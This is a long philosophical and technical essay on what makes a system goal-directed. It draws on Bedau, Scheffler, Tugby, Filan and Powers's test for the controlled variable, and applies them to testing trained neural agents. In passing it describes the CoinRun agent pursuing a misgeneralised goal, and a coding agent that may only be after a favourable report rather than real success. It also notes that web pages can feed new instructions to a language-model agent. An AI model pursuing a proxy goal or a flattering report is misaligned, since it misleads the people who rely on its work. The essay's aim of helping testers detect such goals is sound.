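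The last condition, S6, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, swinging from a balloon above an electromagnet. It hangs from the bob of another pendulum, inside a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the chamber's temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections in this system are very indirect, but it still has no goal.

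Bedau argues against S1, S2 and S6 by adding parts to a pendulum and asking whether it now has a goal. Adding rubber bands or magnets clearly doesn't give it one, but that can't show that no addition would. If someone added a sensor and a motor that drove the bob back to the centre, there would be at least as much reason to say the pendulum had a goal as to say a thermostat does.

### Value to someone

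Bedau argues that equilibrium systems fail to be goal-directed when their behaviour is of no value to anything. If an animal's sense of balance depended on a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, or if people used a marble and bowl to check how stable a surface was, the marble would move exactly as before, but it would have a function and belong to a goal-directed system. Bedau thinks the benefit makes the difference. Greater complexity can't explain it, because a solar system with many planets, rings and moons may contain a simple equilibrium system without having any goal.

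But this comparison doesn't isolate value, because the animal, unlike the solar system, also has feedback mechanisms that use the marble's position to keep the animal upright. A defender of the systems approach could say that these mechanisms supply the goal.

Bedau offers value as a necessary but not sufficient condition, and adds that it can be enough for an appropriate person to have believed or intended the behaviour to be valuable. Roughly, X is good for Y only if Y has interests of its own and X promotes those interests or is part of them. Y's good must also be independent of any value a third party places on Y. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A steady flow of water also keeps a vortex going in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the vortex, which has no interests.

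Reward explains why a trained network has the weights it has, because training favoured whatever earned it. That makes reward the obvious candidate for value, but it doesn't show that the network is any better off for earning it. Anyone claiming that reward is good for the network would first have to show that the network has interests, and pushing it off course can't show that, however often it is done.

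The beneficiary could instead be a person, as with the steam engine and its governor. A network that finds errors in its users' code would then easily count as goal-directed, but the CoinRun agent would not. When it ran past the coin to the end of the level, it did nothing that its reward was meant to encourage, and it is hard to name anyone who benefited, apart from researchers who learned from the failure. Bedau's diagnosis therefore implies that the agent stops being goal-directed just when its goal becomes a problem. It also implies that Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon, which hunts targets nobody chose, has no goal.

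Bedau objects that the behavioural approach assigns the wrong goal to a malfunctioning system. For example, a thermostat with a faulty sensor might hold a room at 30 degrees, and the approach would count 30 degrees as its goal. For someone testing a trained network, that is the right answer, because the thermostat will restore the room to 30 degrees when a window lets in cold air. Value may well matter to whether a system has a purpose in the full sense, but a tester who wants to predict behaviour has to leave it out.

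### What counts as a feedback mechanism

Requiring a negative feedback mechanism would also exclude the marble. Bedau discusses such accounts only in a note, where he asserts that similar conclusions apply to them. Tugby thinks this requirement goes together with Nagel's condition, because it is hard to think of a feedback system whose variables are not independent in Nagel's sense.

A control-theory test works only if people can agree on what feedback is. Wimsatt (1970) observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that the cyberneticians and their critics had both accepted the concept on largely intuitive grounds. In Taylor's paraphrase, an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act indirectly on it to oppose what it is doing. Without the word "indirectly", this fits the marble, since rolling up the side of the bowl produces a force that pushes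 it back down. The equations don't settle whether a system has feedback, because anyone can rewrite 10x = d as x + 9x = d and describe a stiff spring as a soft spring with a feedback loop of gain 9.

An engineer would look for features that the equations leave out. In a thermostat, a wire carries the reading to the heater, and cutting it leaves the sensor and heater in working order. The reading can be wrong, as when a lamp warms the sensor. Sending the reading also takes very little energy compared with the heat it controls. The marble and bowl have none of these features. These differences weaken Bedau's comparison between the governor and the shattered bowl, because unhitching the governor breaks one link and leaves two working machines, whereas shattering the bowl destroys what pushed the marble back.

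A neural agent has at least one link of the right kind, because it receives information about its surroundings as observations, and a tester can alter those without altering the surroundings. But having the link isn't enough. The observations of the agent in the corridor reach its network but don't affect its output. The tester has to show that the output depends on the observations in a way that reduces the error.

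### Bottle caps and livers

The same dispute has arisen in AI safety over *optimisers*, systems that search for or steer towards high values of some quantity. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, examines definitions that say a system optimises a quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. Tests for disturbance rejection also compare what happens with what would have happened without the system's action.

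Filan's counterexample, which came largely from the researcher Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. The cap is just a rigid object that someone designed to keep the water in. Without it, the water would evaporate or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. Comparing the bottle with and without its cap therefore makes the cap an excellent optimiser of water in the bottle, and a tester who knocked the bottle about would record almost perfect disturbance rejection.

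Filan doesn't find this example entirely compelling, because one could count a system as an optimiser only if that is the simplest way to describe it, and it is simpler to describe the cap as a rigid object. So he gives another example, his liver, which is too complicated for that reply to work. If his liver behaved very differently, he would die, and his bank balance would be much lower. It's hard to think of anything the liver could do instead that would make him richer. Still, it would be odd to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

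A well-chosen disturbance works better than the comparison in the case of Filan's liver. If someone takes money out of his bank account, his liver carries on as before, which suggests that it isn't controlling his balance. But if the tester uses only mild poisons, the liver will clear them, Filan will go back to work and his income will recover, so the liver would seem to pass. The tester has to change his bank balance without affecting his health.

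Filan thinks a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system. Gradient ascent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a guess in whichever direction improves it, is recognisable as an optimiser from its steps alone. Such a definition would let developers check a network before running it, which matters if running it is dangerous. Filan wrote in a later review of the post that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed such a definition.

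He also found that the comparison fails in the other direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows from the philosophical literature on responsibility, where a person chooses to do something but would have ended up doing it anyway. Optimisers can be in a similar position. Suppose a second thermostat stands ready to take over if the first fails. Removing the first makes no difference to the temperature, even though that thermostat was doing all the regulating. A tester who compares an agent with its absence should therefore check what would take its place.

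One reader answered Filan by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on in far fewer situations, especially when someone is trying hard to remove it. On this view, the difference is one of degree, and no sharp line separates optimisers from other things.

### Giving the marble a low score

Nagel and Braithwaite held that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, and Tugby wonders why they didn't count the marble as slightly goal-directed. The marble returns to the bottom only while it is inside the bowl, whereas a homing missile can pursue its target across a wide range of conditions.

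The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock have developed this reply. They warn against treating such questions as either/or, and compare them to asking whether someone prefers the city or the country. A New Yorker thinks of the town of Peekskill as the country, while an Alaskan thinks of Fairbanks, which has about the same population, as a big city.

McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, also proposes that every seemingly goal-directed system consists of an entity moving inside something larger that directs it. For a torpedo that homes in on noise, the larger thing is the field of sound around the target ship. If the torpedo strays, it is still inside the field, so the sound can guide it back, and the same field can guide it from many starting points. Babcock and McShea argue that explaining goal-directedness requires fields as well as mechanisms.

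In McShea (2016), *Freedom and purpose in biology*, goal-directedness requires that the smaller entity be partly directed by the field and partly free to wander under local influences. A marble would presumably score low on goal-directedness because gravity and the bowl determine almost everything it does, leaving it very little freedom.

The theory is harder to apply to a network that has learned its goal. If the CoinRun agent runs right when the coin is on the left, it isn't obvious what outside the agent directs it to the right. The layout of the level may help direct it, but so do the weights. McShea tentatively extends the theory to human wants, which suggests that the directing structure can lie inside the agent and influence smaller processes there. A tester using the theory would then have to find that structure inside the network.

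Even if everyone accepts that goal-directedness comes in degrees, someone still has to choose a scale on which the marble scores low. Loop gain doesn't work, because a steep bowl resists pushes better than a shallow one, and a post set in concrete hardly moves at all. The range of pushes isn't much better, because a deep enough bowl returns the marble after very large ones. Measuring whether a system can get around obstacles is more promising. A marble that comes to rest behind a ridge in the side of the bowl stays there, like William James's iron filings behind their card, because it can't climb away from the bottom in order to reach it. The agent that always goes right would be stuck behind any barrier that required a few steps to the left. But this scale is a problem for anyone who started from the thermostat, because a thermostat with one heater and no other way to warm the room would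 score about as low as the marble.

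## Goals that are absent, missed or ambiguous

The criteria of persistence and plasticity wrongly include the marble, and critics complained that they also exclude some systems that do have goals. In 1959 and 1963, the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed Taylor's point that an agent may have a goal it never reaches. Some goals don't even exist. If a system never reaches its goal, an observer may be unable to tell what the goal was.

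### Searching for the Holy Grail

A knight who rides from castle to castle looking for the Holy Grail has a goal if anyone does. Suppose, though, that there is no Grail. Then these three statements can't all be true:

1. The knight's search is goal-directed.
2. Behaviour is goal-directed only if signals from the goal correct it.
3. Something that doesn't exist sends no signals.

It would be strange to deny that the knight's search is goal-directed, because whether he has a goal would then depend on whether the Grail exists. A missing Grail sends no signals, but a tester can deny that the correcting signals must come from the goal. In the heater's equation, u = G(r − x), the sensor measures only *x*, the present temperature. The set point, *r*, can be 20 degrees without any room being at that temperature. A feedback loop needs information about how things are and something to compare it with.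 The knight gets this information at each castle, where he finds that the Grail isn't there and rides on to the next.

Plasticity has the same problem. Tugby's example is scientists searching for a chemical element that doesn't exist. Braithwaite's account requires several routes to the goal, and here there are none. A tester who counted how often the goal was reached would give these scientists a score of zero, the same as people who weren't looking for anything. The tester should ask where the search would end if its object existed. This is easy to test with software. If an agent is searching a company's files for a contract that doesn't exist, the tester can add a matching contract to one of the folders and run the agent again.

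Impossible goals are harder to test, because nobody can bring about the outcome. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to make a program pass two contradictory checks. The tester can fake success by altering the message that the agent reads, so that both checks appear to pass. If the agent stops work when it reads this and continues when the message reports a failure, its behaviour depends on the message. It may be pursuing the impossible outcome, but an agent whose only goal was a favourable report would behave the same way.

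Tugby notes that Andrew Woodfield and Douglas Ehring also doubted whether goal-directed behaviour has to be plastic or persistent. Woodfield's example involved a cuttlefish, and Ehring's a lottery. For example, someone who buys a single lottery ticket is trying to win, but only one number will do, and nothing the buyer does afterwards can affect the draw. Before the purchase, a tester could close the nearest shop and see whether the buyer walks to another, but that would show persistence in getting a ticket, which isn't the same as winning. I think the tester has to concede that a disturbance can reveal a goal only where the system is able to respond.

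### A dog at a closed door

In Scheffler's best-known example, which Tugby retells, a dog in a cave paws at the door, and nobody ever opens it. The dog seems to be trying to get out, but if having a goal requires reaching it, the pawing has no goal. Lowell Nissen, another critic, called theories like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories because they don't allow for failure.

Requiring only that the system *usually* succeeds doesn't help much. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, repeats Ruth Millikan's point that the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, yet hardly any sperm does. Some machines fail every time. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, mentions undamped feedback, in which a machine keeps overshooting its target and never recovers. Similarly, the heater that acts on an hour-old reading never settles the room's temperature, although its output still rises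 after every low reading and falls after every high one.

So a tester can drop the assumption that a system must reach a goal to have one, and look at how the system's action changes with the error. This works for the heater but less well for the dog, because pawing at a door that stays shut neither reduces an error nor changes in any informative way. The dog might be pawing because it likes the noise or because it wants to get out, and the pawing doesn't show which.

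### One behaviour, many goals

Tugby suspects that his baby son has sometimes cried at night while both parents slept through it. Did the baby want milk, or to play, or a cuddle? Nobody came, so the outcome can't tell us. Scheffler's other animal, a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges, raises the same question, since a cat might crouch in that way for a mouse or for a bird. The argument from such cases has three premises:

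1. When behaviour reaches no goal, nothing but the behaviour that occurred can settle what the goal was.
2. That behaviour fits several goals equally well.
3. There is nevertheless a fact about which goal it was.

Philosophers call this problem *underdetermination*. In Tugby's view, if goals are nothing but patterns of behaviour, then in these cases no fact makes one answer right and the others wrong, so the problem is more than a limit on what an observer can find out.

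The critics raised the problem about agents that fail, but it also arises when agents succeed. In training, the CoinRun agent's successes were equally consistent with the goals of reaching the coin, the far right and the wall.

A tester can sometimes deny that there is a fact about which specific goal an agent has. A young baby, for example, may cry from discomfort without having any particular remedy in mind, in which case "relief" describes the goal better than "milk". But whether an agent is after the coin or the wall makes a difference as soon as someone moves the coin. In such cases it is more useful to consider what the system would have done in different circumstances and what is going on inside it, since either might settle the matter when the behaviour that occurred does not.

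### What the dog would have done

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Perhaps the dog's goal was to get out because, if the door had opened in any of various ways, the dog would have left. Nagel sometimes wrote about the water in the blood this way too. On this account, a goal can exist without anyone reaching it.

Nissen's objection, as Tugby interprets it, is that goals can change along the way. Suppose it is freezing outside, and when the door opens, the dog feels the cold and decides to stay in. The counterfactual is then false, although the dog was trying to get out. Nissen had similar cases involving people. One person wants to unlock a door but would give up once they saw how forbidding the lock looks, and another wants to lift a heavy weight but would immediately pull a muscle.

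Changing the counterfactual to "if the door had opened *and the dog's goal had stayed the same*, the dog would have left" makes the account circular, because the counterfactual was supposed to explain what it is to have a goal. Requiring "ideal conditions" is also circular, since these turn out to be conditions in which nothing changes or frustrates the goal. Woodfield considered excluding obstacles instead. But if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the claim becomes that the outcome would have occurred unless something had stopped it, which is true of any outcome.

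Tugby points out that philosophers later had almost the same argument about *dispositions*, such as being fragile or soluble. C. B. Martin argued that a wire can be live even if no current would flow when a conductor touched it, because a device might cut the power at the instant of contact. David Lewis proposed testing the counterfactual while holding fixed whatever inner property makes the wire live, for as long as the current needs to start flowing. The same repair would help with goals. The cat may forget the mouse if someone offers it salmon just as the mouse appears, but not if its psychological state is held fixed.

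Two kinds of counterexample survive Lewis's repair. In the first, something external prevents the behavior without changing the object itself. For example, uranium above a critical mass is disposed to start a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent it. Tugby's example is a bird of prey that would catch its victims if their shadows didn't confuse it. In the second, the counterfactual is true but suggests the wrong goal. Ehring described a bird that systematically misses and only wounds its prey, so wounding looks like its goal. Scheffler's cat, crouching at a mousehole, would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there in the hope of cream.

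### A dial inside the system

The other reply is that the goal is inside the system. Fred Adams argued in 1979 that a feedback system gets its signals from an internal representation of the target rather than from the target itself, and Roger Faber later took a similar view. In a thermostat, the representation might be the position of the dial. *The Things We Do* gives the example of a car's cruise control. The driver presses a button at, say, 65 miles per hour, and that speed becomes the goal. If a hill is too steep for the car to get back to 65, the setting still shows that the goal it missed was 65 and not 60.

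Adams was describing what control theory calls the reference signal, *r*. This also explains how someone can seek the Grail even if it doesn't exist, because people can represent things that aren't there. *Intentional Inexistence* discusses a passage in which the philosopher Franz Brentano described psychological phenomena as having "direction upon an object" and added that the object need not be real. But Brentano thought that only mental phenomena have this feature, which would exclude thermostats. Tugby finds it hard to believe that a thermostat represents anything to itself, and suspects that people who say so are using a metaphor.

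Garson explains why it is hard to say what makes an inner state a representation. Representations can be wrong, and one popular account of error holds that a misrepresentation is a sign that fails to perform its function. But if functions depend on goals, as many philosophers hold, the account is circular, because the goal depends on a representation, the representation depends on a function, and the function depends on the goal.

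One possible solution is to derive functions from another source. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama observe that most work on this approach to meaning, called teleosemantics, relies on what evolution selected. They prefer to start from the way living systems maintain themselves. Neither starting point suits a trained network very well. A network with fixed weights does nothing to maintain itself. Training resembles selection, so a theorist could say that an inner state of the CoinRun agent stands for the coin, since coins earned the reward, and that the agent makes a mistake when it runs past one. That use of "stands for" may be defensible, but it would lead to wrong predictions about where the agent goes.

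Others doubt that goals need representations. *Emotion Regulation* (2019) argues that negative feedback is enough for regulation. Its examples are satiety and habituation (the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus), neither of which seems to involve a represented goal. If that is right, a representation can determine which goal some systems have, but other systems can have goals without one.

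A tester can make considerable progress without deciding what "representation" means. If a state sets the goal, changing that state should change the condition the system restores. Turning the proportional heater's dial from 20 to 15 makes the room settle at 13.5 degrees instead of 18, and the heater then resists disturbances around the new temperature. The test works even if nobody can read the dial, but the tester has to find it. In a trained network, that requires experiments on the network's internal activity.

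### Opening the door again and again

Once a real dog has faced the opening door, it has seen what is outside and may have learned that pawing works, so the first encounter can't be repeated. Philosophers writing about dogs and cats therefore had to imagine the alternatives, but someone testing a network in a simulated world can run them.

When the behaviour begins, the tester saves the network's weights, any memory it carries between steps, the state of the simulated world, and the random seed. Copies can then continue from that moment under different conditions, with no information passing between them. With a language-model agent, the tester can replay the text up to a particular request and change the result of that request.

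Suppose a network controls a simulated dog, and the tester opens the door for 200 copies, each with different random choices. It is mild outside for half of them and freezing for the rest. If 96 leave in the mild weather and only 12 in the freezing weather, the tester can report that the dog goes out unless it is freezing. Nissen's dog was a problem because the theory rested on a single counterfactual, which the cold made false. Here the tester varies the cold like any other condition. The tester can also change the temperature reading alone, by letting the network see the door open in freezing weather while feeding it a false, mild reading. If the dog now goes out, the freezing reading had kept it in.

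The tester also no longer needs the circular condition about the goal staying the same. The tester can list doors, temperatures and times of day beforehand, without mentioning goals, and then report how often the dog leaves. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have made a similar proposal about dispositions, which requires the characteristic response in a suitable proportion of cases. Tugby considers it one of the more promising ideas in that debate, though it too faces a charge of triviality. The tester's score also depends on the list, so if every door on it opened onto a blizzard, the dog would seem content to stay in its cave.

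Copying nearly meets Lewis's requirement, since every copy has the same weights throughout. But a goal may depend on more than weights. A language-model agent can take its goal from its instructions, and a web page it reads halfway through the run may contain new instructions. The tester can't freeze the text as well, because the agent learns that something has changed by reading it. The tester can instead start more copies from later points in the run and find the step at which they begin to behave differently.

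Parents run a crude version of this experiment when a baby cries. They try milk, then a cuddle, then a toy, but by the third attempt the baby has been awake for an hour and may want something else. With a neural network, each remedy could be tried on a fresh copy. Giving milk without a cuddle, and a cuddle without milk, would separate the effects of two things that usually come together.

Testing the cat once it is crouching can't show whether it is after a mouse or cream, because it will go to either. The tester has to change what led to the crouching. If copies of the cat crouch when there is a smell of mouse at the hole, but not when there is a smell of cream, that connects the crouching with mice. For Ehring's bird, the tester has to change the difficulty, for example by using slower prey. A bird that was trying to kill should then start killing, whereas one that was trying to wound should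 go on wounding.

Some ambiguity will remain after any number of runs. A dog that wants to be outside and a dog that wants to be outside until next Tuesday behave alike in every test that ends before then. The tester can rule out an alternative goal only if someone has thought of it and built a situation where it would lead to different behavior. The tester also can't copy the whole world. If an agent has emailed a supplier, the tester can reset the agent but not the supplier, and a simulated supplier may answer differently from the real one.

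### Does the goal explain the runs?

Tugby also asks whether the dog would go through the open door because it has the goal of getting out, or whether having that goal just consists in the fact that it would go through. He compares this to Socrates' question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Tugby adds that something must make the counterfactual about the dog true, and he suspects that it will be the dog's goals or intentions. A theory meant to explain goals in other terms can't appeal to those.

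The weights, the inputs and the computer's arithmetic determine what each copy of a network does, or the probability of each thing it might do, so the counterfactuals can be true without a goal making them true. Someone who shares Tugby's view that goals are real and irreducible can still say that the weights give the network a goal, and that the goal explains why so many different runs end outside the cave. An opponent can say that "goal" is only a short name for the fact that so many runs end there. Both expect the same result from every run, so no run can show which of them is right.

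In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) distinguishes what makes a process goal-directed from how we can tell that it is. Nagel had rejected the biologist Ernst Mayr's view that an internal program makes a process goal-directed, partly because nobody can observe the program. Okasha replies that Mayr could still be right about what goal-directedness is, even if we have to judge it from behaviour. By the same reasoning, an agent's behaviour in reruns can be good evidence that it has a goal, whether or not having the goal consists in behaving that way.

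Both questions matter again when the tester has to predict what the network will do in a situation that isn't on the list. If a hundred copies left through a hundred different doors, the tester has some reason to expect the next copy to leave through a window. The prediction would be safer if the tester also knew that a single state inside the network had caused all of them to leave, and that this state would still have the same effect when the exit was a window.

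## Finding what an agent controls by disturbing it

Opening a door for 200 copies of a simulated dog shows how often the dog leaves, but the tester thought to count this only because getting out was a likely goal. An unfamiliar agent affects many things at once, and the tester has to work out which of them it is trying to control. William Powers, who developed perceptual control theory, devised the test for the controlled variable to do this, and called it "the nearest approach I know of to mind reading".

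### The procedure

Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, gives the test in nine steps, which reduce to six:

1. Guess a variable that the system might control.
2. Predict how far a disturbance would move the variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply disturbances of various sizes and directions, and measure how far the variable really moves.
4. If it moves about as far as predicted, drop the guess. If it moves much less, find what is opposing the disturbance and check that the system's own action is responsible.
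5. Find the sensor through which the system could detect the variable, and block it. The variable should now move as far as predicted.
6. If it doesn't, try another sensor, or revise the guess and start again.

Powers illustrates the steps with a life-sized statue that tilts less than it should when someone pushes it. If an iron rod is propping it up from behind, the prediction was wrong because it left out the rod, and there is no sign of control. But suppose the base tilts against every push by just the right amount, and wires run from its motors to a black box. When the experimenter covers a nearby photocell, some floodlights come on, but the statue still resists. The experimenter then finds four strain gauges in the base and disconnects them, after which a push tilts the statue.

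The gauges measure where the load presses on the base, which is not quite the same as the statue's tilt. If a visitor hung a heavy bag on the statue's arm, the box would probably lean the statue over to bring the load back to the centre. Someone who had concluded that the box keeps the statue upright would fail to predict this.

A controlled variable can change over time. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes an experiment in which a person used a handle to move a cursor up and down a screen in a slow rhythm. When a computer began pushing the cursor at random, the cursor kept roughly to its rhythm while the handle's movements became irregular. The person was controlling a pattern over time, which anyone looking for a constant position would have missed.

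### What a gain of 9 does to the variance

If the weather alone would make an unregulated room's temperature vary with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the heater with a loop gain of 9 reduces that to 1 degree, because only one tenth of each disturbance gets through. The heater cancels the other nine tenths, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 9 degrees.

The temperature is the sum of the heater's contribution and the weather's. If the two varied independently, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, would add up:

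expected variance = 9² + 10² = 81 + 100 = 181

observed variance = 1² = 1

Marken (2001), in *More Mind Readings*, defines the *stability factor* as the expected variance divided by the observed variance, which here is 181. A variable that the system isn't controlling should score about 1. If the system's action makes the variable less stable, as positive feedback does, the score falls below 1. Powers had earlier used a different scale, on which zero means no control and negative numbers mean control, so a stability factor can't be interpreted without knowing which scale was used.

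The expected variance of 181 is for a room in which the heater's output varies just as much but independently of the weather. With the heater off, the variance would be 100. The experimenter can calculate the expected variance without switching the system off. This requires only a record of the action, a record of the disturbance, and knowledge of how each affects the variable.

For a proportional loop with gain *G*, Marken's ratio is G² + (1 + G)² when only the disturbance varies. The ratio is 1 at a gain of zero, 5 at a gain of 1 and 19,801 at a gain of 99. Because it rises so steeply with gain, a score of 181 doesn't mean that a system controls a variable 181 times as well as a system that ignores it.

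### Why the action follows the disturbance

Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, notes that a thermostat's output correlates with the weather outside, which it doesn't sense, and hardly at all with the room's temperature, which it does. Someone who had never heard of control would therefore probably notice the thermostat's relationship to the weather and miss its relationship to the room's temperature.

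The simple algebra doesn't quite produce this result, because when the disturbance is the only thing that varies, the room's temperature is perfectly correlated with it, though it varies only a tenth as much. Real sensors also make errors. Suppose the gain is 99 and the sensor's readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The weather now moves the room's temperature by only 0.1 of a degree, while the sensor's errors move it by 0.99, because the heater responds to them as if the temperature had changed. The temperature's correlation with the weather drops to about 0.1. The heater's output still has a correlation of −0.995 with the weather, since the weather accounts for almost all of the output's variation.

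Powers found much the same in people. When practised subjects held a cursor steady against a disturbance they couldn't see, the correlation between the handle and the disturbance was normally above 0.99 in size. The correlation of the cursor with either one was normally below 0.1. Someone using ordinary statistical analysis would conclude that the subjects were responding to the disturbance and ignoring the cursor, even though the cursor was the only thing they could have based their movements on.

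The strength of an agent's reaction can also mislead. Marken describes a demonstration with two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter pulls on one band, and the subject pulls on the other to keep the knot over a mark on the table. With matching bands, the subject's finger moves as far as the experimenter's. If the subject's band is much thicker, the finger moves less and the subject seems less responsive, even though only the band has changed. Powers calls this the *behavioural illusion*: when control is good, the relation between disturbance and action depends on the physical links between them, so we can learn little about the organism from it. Similarly, a robot with powerful motors may need only small commands to resist a push, so the size of its commands is a poor guide to how firmly it resists.

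### Telling rival guesses apart

Powers also tried a display with four cursors, each drifting under its own random disturbance. The handle moved all four at once, pushing the first and third one way and the second and fourth the other. Subjects chose one cursor and held it steady. Because the handle affected every cursor, its movements alone did not show which one a subject had chosen.

The stability factor distinguished the chosen cursor from the others. On Powers's scale, the chosen cursor typically scored between −4 and −9, while the others scored between −1 and +1 on short runs and close to 0 on ten-minute runs. Short runs are less reliable because the handle can move with or against an unrelated disturbance by chance. Powers then covered cursors with a cardboard strip. Control ended when he covered the chosen cursor, but covering any of the others made no difference.

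Marken made the problem harder by asking people to keep a shape moving. A joystick moved a square and a diamond together, while a separate random disturbance also moved each shape. The subject moved one shape back and forth in any pattern, then switched to the other whenever a tone sounded. Both shapes moved around the screen for ten minutes, and an observer could not tell from their paths which one the subject meant to move. Marken calculated the square's stability factor throughout and tabulated its value just before each of seven tones.

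| Shape the subject was moving | First subject | Second subject |
|---|---|---|
| Square (four readings) | 1.20 to 1.43 | 1.62 to 2.01 |
| Diamond (three readings) | 0.86 to 1.13 | 0.73 to 1.14 |

These ratios are far smaller than 181, but the subjects may still have controlled the square well. If a subject makes the square follow an intended path perfectly, the joystick movements have to both produce the path and cancel the disturbance. The expected variance is then the variance of the path plus twice that of the disturbance, while the observed variance is that of the path alone. Perfect control therefore gives a ratio of 2 when the path's variance is twice the disturbance's. Because the stability factor depends on the subject's goal as well as how well the subject achieves it, it is a poor scale for comparing agents with different goals.

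Marken treated values above 1.2 as evidence of control because chance would produce one only 5% of the time. As a check, a subject moved the joystick without looking at the screen. Six of the seven readings were between 0.92 and 1.10, but the last was 1.26. One false alarm isn't surprising, since seven independent readings would include at least one about 30% of the time. The regular alternation in the other two series is much stronger evidence than any single value.

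In these experiments the researcher knew all the candidates, having put them on the screen, but a researcher studying how baseball players catch fly balls has no such list. One suggestion was that fielders run so as to cancel the ball's *optical acceleration*, the rate at which its image appears to speed up or slow down. Marken reports that McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser tested this in 1995 with a video camera on the fielder's shoulder, using balls hit along different paths as the disturbances. The optical acceleration varied a great deal from one path to another, so the fielders apparently weren't controlling it. The ball's image kept to a nearly straight line whatever path the ball took, and McBeath and colleagues concluded that fielders control the straightness of the line.

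Marken's later model of fielders fitted their running best when it controlled a third variable, the image's velocity. The two results needn't conflict, because an image that moves up and across at constant speeds also traces a straight line. The line could therefore be a by-product of controlling velocity. A variable can be very stable just because the system is controlling a closely related one. To tell which is controlled, an experimenter needs a disturbance that affects only one of them, such as a gust that changes the image's speed along the line without bending the line.

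Sometimes the subject can't counteract the disturbance that would separate two guesses about what they are controlling. Suppose someone has to keep a cursor level with a moving target some distance to its side. They might be controlling the vertical gap, or the angle of the line joining the cursor to the target. Increasing the horizontal distance between the two changes the angle, but the subject can't reduce that distance. For such cases, Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, recommends simulating a controller for each guess and seeing which one behaves more like the person. At a wider separation, the same vertical gap makes a smaller angle. The error is therefore smaller for the angle controller, which corrects it more weakly and tracks less well, while the gap controller tracks as well as before.

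Testing one guess at a time is slow. Flach notes that frequencies can serve as signatures, so an experimenter can disturb each variable at a different frequency and look for those frequencies in the system's action. A linear system responds to a wave at the wave's own frequency. Human responses also contain other frequencies, so the experimenter has to check that each disturbance frequency stands out from this background.

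With all of these methods, the experimenter still has to guess what the agent might be controlling. Powers counted at least 16 fixed arrangements that a subject could control on the four-cursor screen, such as keeping two cursors level or three in a straight line, and an unlimited number of moving patterns. Some subjects couldn't think of anything to control except single cursors until Powers gave them broad hints, and an experimenter may have the same difficulty.

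### Does blocking the sensor exclude the marble?

Marken argues that applying the test to something that isn't a control system does no harm, and gives the example of a metal ball rolling down a slope. If the ball were controlling its acceleration, changing the slope would have little effect on that acceleration. But the acceleration changes as Newton's laws predict, so the ball fails the test.

This is an easy case, because nothing about a slope holds a ball's acceleration steady. A marble in a bowl is harder, because a push moves it much less far than it would move a marble on a table, and it comes back. Including the bowl in the prediction, as we should have included the statue's iron rod, would leave no missing effect to explain, since a physicist who knows the bowl's shape can predict where the marble will go. But we would then have to decide which forces belong in the prediction and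 which might be control, and the test was supposed to decide that for us. The same reasoning would also rule out a thermostat, because the physicist could predict its effect on a room from its circuit diagram.

Blocking the sensor is a better test. The marble and the stiff spring fail it because they have no sensor to block. For example, nobody can hide the marble's position from the bowl without also stopping the bowl from pushing it back. The agent in the corridor fails because it still ends up at the right-hand wall with its observations blanked out.

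If the experimenter finds no sensor, Powers concludes only that "no control system is proven to exist", since the search may have missed a sensor. Sometimes a single part is both sensor and actuator. In a toilet cistern, a float rises with the water and its arm closes the valve. Holding the float still stops it from detecting the level but also jams the valve, so the experimenter can't tell which of the two ended control. Bending the arm is more informative because the cistern then settles at a new level and returns to it when disturbed, as we would expect if the float senses the water level.

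When a system's sensor is easy to find, giving it a false reading can also be more informative than disabling it. If the heater's sensor is made to read 5 degrees too high, the room should settle at 13.5 degrees instead of 18, just as it does when the dial is turned down by 5. Disabling a sensor gives a less specific test, because many systems do badly without one for all sorts of reasons. A blindfolded fielder will fail to catch the ball whatever he was controlling. Powers's cardboard strip was informative because it hid one cursor and left the rest of the screen in view.

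A system may also keep acting from memory for a while. Someone who shuts their eyes halfway across a familiar room will probably still reach the door. The experimenter should therefore apply a new disturbance after blocking the sensor, such as spinning the person around several times.

Several loops may control the same variable. Suppose a room has two heaters, each with its own sensor and a gain of 9. Together they have a gain of 18, so a disturbance of 10 degrees moves the room by 10/19, or about half a degree. If an experimenter freezes one sensor's reading, the same disturbance moves the room by 1 degree. Control is worse but not lost, since without it the room would move the full 10 degrees. According to Powers's rule, if control isn't lost, the blocked sensor is the wrong one. An experimenter who followed this rule and blocked each sensor in turn would wrongly reject both. To avoid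 this mistake, the experimenter can measure how much control deteriorates, and block the sensors together as well as one at a time. As the number of sensors grows, there are soon too many combinations to try.

### Means and ends

A variable can pass every step of the test without being the system's goal. Suppose a boiler keeps its water at 60 degrees because a controller in the living room has set that target. If cold water enters the tank, the burner fires harder, and if someone holds the tank sensor's reading fixed, the burner stops compensating. The boiler therefore passes the test for controlling its water temperature.

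Suppose the experimenter now disturbs the room instead of the tank. On a freezing night, the controller raises the water's set point to 70 degrees, and when someone lights a fire in the room, it lowers the set point to 40. The room stays near its own set point in both cases. This shows that the system controls the water temperature as a means of controlling the room temperature, which disturbing only the tank would not show.

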